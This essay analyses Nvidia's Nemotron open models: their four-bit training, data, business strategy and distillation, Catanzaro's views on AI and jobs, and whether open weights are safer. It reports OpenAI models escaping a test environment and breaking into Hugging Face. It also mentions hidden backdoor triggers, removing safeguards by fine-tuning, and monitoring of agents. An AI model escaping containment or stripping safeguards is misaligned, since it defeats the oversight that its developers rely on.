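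It also uses mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that uses about 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. Each expert layer has 512 experts and picks 22 per token. The layer compresses the token's representation from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 before sending it to them. Each expert then needs less computation, so the model can have more of them.

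### Training in four bits

Language models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, which can represent about 65,000 values, while four bits can represent only 16. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, uses 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how Nvidia makes so few values usable. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and each matrix has another scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the block's scale factor is 0.02, ignoring the matrix's factor, because dividing 0.12 by 0.02 gives 6, the largest value in the format. Dividing 0.045 by the same factor gives 2.25, which rounds to 2 and becomes 0.04 when multiplied by 0.02 again.

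At 16 bits each, 550 billion parameters take up 1,100 gigabytes. At four bits they take up 275, or about 309 with the block scales, which add half a bit per parameter. That makes 4.5 bits per parameter by Nvidia's definition of the format, though Turing Post gives 4.75. Training in four bits saves less memory because it keeps a master copy of the parameters at 32 bits, which takes up 2,200 gigabytes for a model this size. The main benefit in training is speed. Nvidia's GB200 chips multiply matrices four times as fast in four bits as in 16, and its GB300 chips six times as fast.

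Small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens of four-bit training. Nvidia keeps about 15% of the layers in higher precision, mostly near the end of the network, because training fails if every layer uses four bits. It also spreads unusually large values across their neighbours. It rounds gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter changes, up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. A gradient of 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2.25.

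Nvidia tested the method on a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, against a version trained in eight bits.

| Test | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36% | 76.57% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 62.62% | 62.58% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08% | 92.27% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32% | 81.48% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93% | 57.43% |
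| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11% | 55.91% |

Nvidia highlights MMLU-Pro, where the two models score nearly the same. Their other scores differ by up to about three points in either direction, and with only one run of each kind, it is hard to tell a real loss from noise. The four-bit model did worse on both programming tests, which Nvidia suspects is noise.

The later result for Ultra is more persuasive. At three points in Ultra's 20-trillion-token training, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in 16 bits. The copies' training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from the original's by less than 0.4% on average. Because the copies had all started from four-bit training, they only approximate a model trained in 16 bits throughout. Ultra's training became unstable late on, but switching to 16 bits didn't fix that, which suggests four-bit training wasn't the cause. *What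 Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and confirmed that some layers have to stay in higher precision.

In January 2026 Catanzaro said nobody had publicly trained models like Super and Ultra in four bits. By March, according to Turing Post, he was saying nobody outside Nvidia had ever done so at this scale. The January claim is safer, because closed labs rarely disclose such details.

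### Data and experiments

Catanzaro counts datasets as part of accelerated computing. He said on NVIDIA's podcast that a better dataset had made pre-training four times faster, meaning that a model needs a quarter of the computing to reach the same quality. He was comparing versions of Nvidia's own data, whereas Turing Post gives the same factor for Nvidia's data compared with standard open web datasets.

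Nvidia's smaller experiments show how much the training data can matter, at least for the skills it targets. Adding legal datasets late in a Nemotron model's training raised its average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. Another dataset, which Nvidia generated from the training questions of public benchmarks, raised the score on GPQA, a science test, from 30.8 to 41.9. Nvidia kept the test questions out of the dataset, but some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of exam.

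At GTC 2026, Catanzaro said that usually less than a third of the computing behind a model goes into building the model itself. Experiments and generating synthetic data use most of the rest. In an extreme case, Nvidia's work on Indian languages, the company generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 languages but set aside only 10 billion tokens for Indian-language text in the training stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Scores on Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Nvidia said it would release the whole collection, which would let other developers use the part it didn't need.

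This is a strong argument for publishing more than weights, because a lab that downloads only the finished model still has to repeat the experiments to build a different one.

### Nemotron's two jobs

On Nvidia's podcast in September 2025, Catanzaro listed supporting the community as Nemotron's first goal and helping with Nvidia's own designs as its second. Four months later, in Interconnects, he reversed the order. He said job number one was to let Nvidia "continue to exist as a company". "This is actually a business decision", he said, adding that Nvidia was not being charitable.

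Nvidia trains language models partly to learn what its chips should do well. An accelerated computer is fast at a few kinds of work and leaves the rest to other machines, so Nvidia has to know years ahead which kinds will matter. Customers such as Meta won't tell it, because their findings are expensive and closely guarded. Nvidia therefore risks building features that people don't use enough. Catanzaro's example is sparsity, which saves work by skipping zeros. Nvidia's GPUs have supported it for several generations, and he thinks it is still underused. For four-bit arithmetic, Nvidia built the hardware and also trained large models to show that it worked.

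Nvidia also uses Nemotron to enlarge the market. It works with companies of every size, so it can gain whenever more of them build AI. In The Sequence's *NVIDIA’s Chris Alexiuk Talks About Nemotron, GPUs and Agentic AI*, the interviewer asked whether this was "classic commoditize-your-complement", the strategy of making a product cheap so that people buy more of whatever they use with it, and the description fits. Nathan Lambert, the host of Interconnects, suggested to Catanzaro that open models also keep researchers on Nvidia's chips instead of AMD's. Catanzaro said that Nvidia welcomed competition but was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

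Only the market job clearly requires Nvidia to give the models away, since it could learn what chips to build from models it kept private. Catanzaro's answer, in ByteByteGo's paraphrase, is that it is easy to fool yourself about a private model, and releasing it guards against that. This is true, but a company could get much of the same benefit by testing models with selected customers. Cohen makes a better argument, which is that Nvidia can sell a faster chip but can deliver a better training method to the whole industry only by teaching it.

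NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists what the company had published by August: weights, recipes, more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data, about 50 million post-training examples and 55 environments in which models practise tasks. The environments may be especially useful, since Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that the main bottleneck was now their variety, not data or computing. Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, so it may have repeated some text or left some unreleased. Lambert pointed out that publishing pre-training data carries legal risk, and Catanzaro said Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about some of these investments before 2025.

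### Invitation and not control

Nvidia's language-model work used to be split among separate groups that each had their own models and datasets and wanted their own GPUs. Catanzaro once considered forbidding AI researchers to publish papers unless their work was clearly part of Nemotron. He dropped the idea because he thought it would cause resentment, and he now describes his method as "invitation and not control".

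In January 2026 about 500 people worked on Nemotron more or less full-time, and Nvidia invited about 2,000 to a meeting about it. The project has around twenty areas, each led by one "pilot in command", who collects ideas and decides how to test them. Anyone at Nvidia can see the proposals on an internal website. Academic researchers usually test one idea at a time, but the Nemotron teams also run what Catanzaro calls integration studies, in which they combine as many as a hundred ideas and check whether the result beats the previous version.

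The collaboration is somewhat less voluntary than it sounds. Catanzaro, Cohen and Kari Briski, the third leader, first agreed among themselves that the groups should unite, then repeated the message constantly. ByteByteGo's account adds that teams that work together can expect more resources than teams that work alone. That is a strong incentive in a field where researchers always need more GPUs.

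Nvidia extended the approach to other companies in March 2026 with the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include Mistral, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Sarvam, Black Forest Labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Catanzaro said each project would have its own partners, licence and goals, and that the first would be a base model trained jointly by Nvidia and Mistral. Turing Post called the coalition "open in output and centralized in coordination", because Nvidia provides the computing power and the announcement gave members no formal say in running the coalition.

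### Chinese models and distillation

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the model with three leading Chinese ones. Nvidia says its model is about as accurate as the others across a range of tests and produces more tokens per second on the same hardware.

| Chinese model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ultra's throughput advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 40 billion | 5.9× |
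| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4.8× |
| Qwen-3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1.6× |

Ultra's Mamba layers probably account for much of its speed, because the test asked for very long answers. Active parameters can't explain it, since Ultra uses more of them than any of the other models. But Nvidia ran Ultra with its own TensorRT-LLM software and the others with vLLM, which may have widened the gap. The other models were also Ultra's competitors as of June, and newer versions of GLM and Kimi have since come out. In October, Nvidia reported that the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super had overtaken Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with 51.78%, and had 1.9 times the throughput of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

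Nvidia's fact sheet acknowledges that the company measured most of its published results itself. It also says that the case for Nemotron rests on economics, not on topping a leaderboard, which is sensible given how strong the best closed models are. Nvidia expects customers to use an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the thousands of routine steps that follow.

Catanzaro has praised Alibaba's Qwen models as a help to the whole field. In *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation*, he also presented Nvidia's releases as supporting innovation in the United States. Nemotron depends partly on Chinese work, since Nvidia used Qwen3 models to write factual questions, summarise court cases and produce worked reasoning for Ultra's training data.

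This is a form of distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Closed labs commonly forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Open weights also allow a more thorough version. For a trillion tokens of its training, Nemotron 3.5 Super learned to match the probabilities that Ultra gave to possible next tokens, which give a student model much more information than a single chosen word. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal these probabilities. Nvidia now has its own large teacher model in Ultra, and because it publishes the weights, other labs can train their models on Ultra in the same way.

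### Whether Nvidia will keep doing it

Lambert reminded Catanzaro that Meta's open Llama models had depended on Mark Zuckerberg's vision, and that the effort faded when Zuckerberg changed his mind. Catanzaro answered by citing the two jobs. He later told ByteByteGo that Nvidia's commitment was long-term and compared it to CUDA, whose value took more than a decade to become clear.

Nvidia has a firmer reason to give models away than Meta had, because it sells the machines people use to train and run open models. It will probably keep building models for as long as it designs AI chips. It is less certain to keep publishing them, because that depends on open models bringing in more business than they cost, and Nvidia's figures don't show whether they do. ByteByteGo reports 100 million downloads for the Nemotron family, but downloads don't measure GPU sales, and the weights could also help customers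 who run them on a rival's chips. Nvidia's largest customers also include closed labs, which might come to see Nemotron as a competitor.

If Nvidia stopped giving its models away, people could keep the ones they had already downloaded. But Catanzaro thinks every model in this field is obsolete before it ships, so by his account those copies would not help them for long. The datasets and recipes would probably stay useful for longer, because another lab could use them to train the next model.

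## AI as infrastructure, and whether open AI is safer

When Nathan Lambert asked for predictions at the end of the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro said he isn't very good at making them and talked about what he believes instead. He thinks of AI as infrastructure, like the internet. Shops and hospitals use the internet in very different ways, and he credits its open technology with letting them work out how. He expects AI to strengthen existing organisations and to create applications nobody has thought of yet. He contrasted this view with the singularity some people expect, in which someone declares that AI has reached general intelligence, the world is different forever, and all humans have lost their jobs.

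In the same interview, Catanzaro called the AI market "the most important market in the history of humanity". He also said that many of his friends disagree with him about the singularity.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Catanzaro argues that intelligence has many forms, and that whenever people try to define it, they find more forms they missed. He called a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad an extraordinary achievement for a model, but it didn't put him out of work, because he doesn't solve mathematics problems all day. He also jokes that an IQ test or a list of SAT scores would be a poor way to choose a company's next chief executive.

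He is right that such tests leave a lot out, but the joke is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone on the shortlist would probably score well, so small differences in score would predict little even if the job required a lot of intelligence.

The bigger problem is that a system could have many abilities even if no single test measures them all. AI has already gone far beyond Olympiad problems, and it can keep acquiring other skills. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. An employer would see a tool that constantly needs help and then, after fairly small improvements, one that rarely does. Real jobs are messier, but a job with many parts can still change suddenly. Catanzaro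 would have kept his job after the Olympiad result whether the change was going to be slow or fast, so we can't infer from his example which it will be.

### Stored energy and private knowledge

Catanzaro compares intelligence to potential energy, like that of water behind a dam. In his analogy, it becomes kinetic energy only when people give it a platform and apply it properly. This is one of his reasons for supporting open models, which let each organisation find its own use for the intelligence.

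The comparison explains why a powerful technology can have little effect for years. Nvidia's hardware for skipping zeros is a good example, since Catanzaro says people still don't use it enough. But a programmer has to choose to use that hardware, whereas an AI agent can look for tools and take actions by itself once someone gives it a goal.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where Nvidia and many others publish models. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount the incident in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. OpenAI's staff had put the models to work but meant to keep that work inside the test, so the escape was an accident.

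Catanzaro's other reason for expecting AI to strengthen organisations is that each has "secrets that only they know". A company has its own data and ways of thinking about its customers, so he expects it to know better than anyone else how to apply AI. This is a good reason to expect many different uses of AI instead of one laboratory running everything.

A company's secrets are a weaker reason to expect people to keep their jobs, because the company can give those secrets to an AI agent. Much of what a company knows is in its documents, code and messages. Open models make this knowledge easier to hand over. On NVIDIA's podcast, Catanzaro said that a business can run Nemotron on a local machine with no internet connection, and that its existing security rules can cover the sensitive data. Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to transfer, and so is a customer's trust in a particular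 person. Still, a company could keep its secrets and its customers while employing far fewer people. Catanzaro treats strengthening institutions as an alternative to replacing humans, but both could happen at once.

### AI that works on AI

In his conversation with Lambert, Catanzaro didn't discuss the feedback loop behind the most common argument for a singularity. If AI can do AI research, each generation of models can help build a better one, and progress may keep accelerating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Altman must have meant something different from the event that Catanzaro rejects, because most people still had jobs at the time.

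In September 2026, Anthropic published figures relevant to the loop. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the share was below 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

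Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages. Claude studied how people had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. That model could have rated automation too high and inflated the 26%, but this would explain the rise only if its ratings had become much more inflated in six months. The method also shows how a company can give private knowledge to an AI model, since Claude worked out how Anthropic's staff do their jobs by reading the company's files.

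Even so, 26% is not enough to make research speed up explosively. If it is a share of working time, cutting that time to zero would make research about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would remain. Claude's help with the remaining work would add to that, but the speed of research would still depend largely on people.

That fits Catanzaro's view of AI as something people apply. But he rejects the singularity as a future event, and a share that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months is a poor basis for ruling it out.

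His remarks about computing offer a better argument against a sudden jump. He told Lambert that computing remains one of the fundamental challenges in AI. In April 2026 he told Goldman, in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that his researchers mostly complain about wanting more GPUs, and that Huang sometimes answers, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold". A million AI researchers would have to compete for the same chips. They could find methods that need less computing, so the shortage would slow the loop without necessarily stopping it.

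### The Axios remark

In April 2026 Catanzaro told Axios that for his team, the cost of computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees". This is his most widely repeated comment on AI and jobs, though it probably wasn't about jobs. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* set the remark beside a report that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year, and suggested that human labour might turn out to be more cost-efficient.

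Other outlets went further. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, took the remark as a sign that AI costs more than the workers it might replace. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees* made the same comparison. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* referred to the computing as "AI workers" in its headline, although the article acknowledged that Catanzaro hadn't specified whether he meant the total cost or the cost of an average worker's work.

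To compare the cost of AI with that of human workers, you need to know what each costs to do the same work. Catanzaro compared two parts of one team's budget, which doesn't show whether one could replace the other for less money. An airline, for example, can spend more on fuel than on pilots and still need both.

His team trains models, and he said at GTC that most of the computing behind a model goes to experiments and synthetic data. Commenters on Hacker News raised this objection soon after the story spread, and one who knew the team's work was confident that the computing bill came from experiments on Nvidia's own GPUs, not from coding assistants. Goldman puts the price of a chip at more than $30,000, so ten GPUs for each researcher would cost over $300,000 per person before electricity. Nvidia presumably pays less for its own chips, but when they are scarce, every GPU the team uses is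 one the company can't sell.

The pattern is normal for companies that build models. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spend more on computing than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

Some of the bill may still come from AI tools. Catanzaro told Goldman that his team "uses AI very deeply in our work" and wants higher limits. He doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of the bill. But his researchers use those tools alongside the GPUs, and he was asking for more computing for them, not for fewer people.

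Rogelberg supports the comparison with a 2024 MIT study, which found that automation would be worth the cost in only 23% of roles where vision is a main part of the work. That study did compare machines and people on the same tasks, but it concerned computer vision two years earlier and has little to do with the cost of training Nemotron. Uber is a better example for the press's argument because it was paying for AI tools that its employees used in their ordinary work. However, Uber had encouraged that use with leaderboards, so its bill reflects how much employees used the tools but not how much useful work resulted.

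### What people can inspect

ByteByteGo's account of its interview with Catanzaro describes safety as a side benefit of openness, because more people can inspect open technology and find its problems, much as everyone who uses the open internet helps make it more secure. On NVIDIA's podcast, he said that "if you don't know what's in a technology, it's harder to trust it". He wants businesses to be able to check how a model was built before they integrate it deeply into their work.

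This reasoning works well for ordinary open-source software. A programmer can read the code, find a fault and fix it, and everyone else can install the fix. Reading a model's weights is much less useful. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, and a single weight usually has no meaning a person could recognise. If someone had trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, the phrase would not appear anywhere in the weights.

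Dario Amodei, Catanzaro's former colleague at Baidu, makes this objection. According to Fortune (2025), he called the open-source debate a "red herring" because language models are fundamentally opaque.

Besides reading a model's weights, people who have them can run as many tests as they like, record what happens inside the network, and change parts of it to see the effect. A service that returns only text allows much less of this. Outside researchers can therefore find problems in an open model that they would probably miss in a closed one.

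Nvidia also publishes much of its training data, which is a better answer to Amodei than the weights alone. A company can search the data for material it objects to. Jonathan Cohen, who leads Nemotron with Catanzaro, said on the podcast that a company could leave out any data its policies rule out and train its own version. That is an advantage for a government or a large business, but few organisations can afford to retrain a large model just to check it.

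Nobody can read all the data either. Reading 10 trillion tokens at 300 words a minute without a break would take a person more than 40,000 years. People have to search the data with software, which mostly finds what they thought to look for. Some of a model's behaviour also comes from practice on tasks, so it doesn't appear anywhere in the training text.

Finding a fault also does not fix it. Developers usually have to train the model further or add a filter around it, and they may not know whether this has removed the fault or only made it rarer.

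### Safeguards and copies

A more serious objection to open weights is that they let people who want to do harm remove a model's safeguards. Models usually refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, but anyone with the weights can train the model on examples of obeying such requests until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing than building the model did.

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can also monitor what it does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. It also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Nvidia can't monitor a copy of Nemotron on someone else's computer in this way. It publishes safety models that filter unsafe content,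 which a responsible business can install but an attacker will leave out.

Nvidia can't recall the copies either. An old model may be useless to a business that needs the best one but still good enough for fraud or a cyberattack. People can also keep improving it with newer training methods, including those Nvidia publishes. Catanzaro's view that every model is obsolete before it ships is therefore only partly reassuring.

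Defenders of open models can reasonably reply that one more release may add little danger. If Nvidia had kept Ultra private, an attacker could have downloaded a Chinese model of similar ability. This argument is strong while Nemotron remains behind the best closed models. It would become weaker if Nvidia released a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model had.

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. But OpenAI could shut those models down or change them afterwards, which no developer can do with models that thousands of people have downloaded.

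### Whether variety helps

Supporters of open AI also argue that many different models are safer than a few closed ones. If most organisations depended on the same three systems, one fault could affect them all at once. Catanzaro's case for variety is mostly about usefulness. He said on NVIDIA's podcast that AI is not a "one size fits all solution", and he told Lambert that he was excited about closed models too. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski similarly calls for a mix of models and rejects the idea that open and closed ones are in a contest.

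Variety improves safety only if the models fail in different ways, and openness can make that less likely by making it easy for everyone to build on the same model. For example, ByteByteGo explains that Nvidia's own models for humanoid robots and self-driving cars both use Cosmos, its model of the physical world, to reason about what they see. If Cosmos were wrong about a situation, the robots and the cars might make the same mistake. Thousands of customised versions of Nemotron could also share a fault, though their owners could at least study and replace the shared part, which customers of a closed service can't do.

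### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Catanzaro does not discuss misuse, regulation or catastrophic risk in either of his two fully transcribed conversations. When he talks about trust on NVIDIA's podcast, he means whether a business can rely on a model to solve its problems and handle its data. That leaves out people who never chose to use the model. For example, if someone uses an open model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim gains little from the attacker being able to inspect its training data.

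He also said on the podcast that open technologies tend to develop faster, because people share what they learn instead of reinventing it. He counts this as a benefit, but it is a reason to be wary of openness for people who worry that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. He did not say in either conversation what test result, if any, would lead Nvidia to keep a model private.

Huang has spoken about these questions more directly. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he told the journalist Ezra Klein that laboratories shouldn't ship models they can't control. He also supported auditors for AI and called Geoffrey Hinton's warnings irresponsible. In October, while promoting open models in Europe, he said that AI was "completely in our control", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026).

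Huang's rule about shipping is more demanding for Nvidia than for a closed laboratory such as OpenAI, which can withdraw a model from its service the next day if it turns out to be dangerous. Nvidia has only one chance to decide whether to release an open model. An auditor would have to test the model before its release, checking both the version Nvidia trained and what it could do after someone removed its safeguards.
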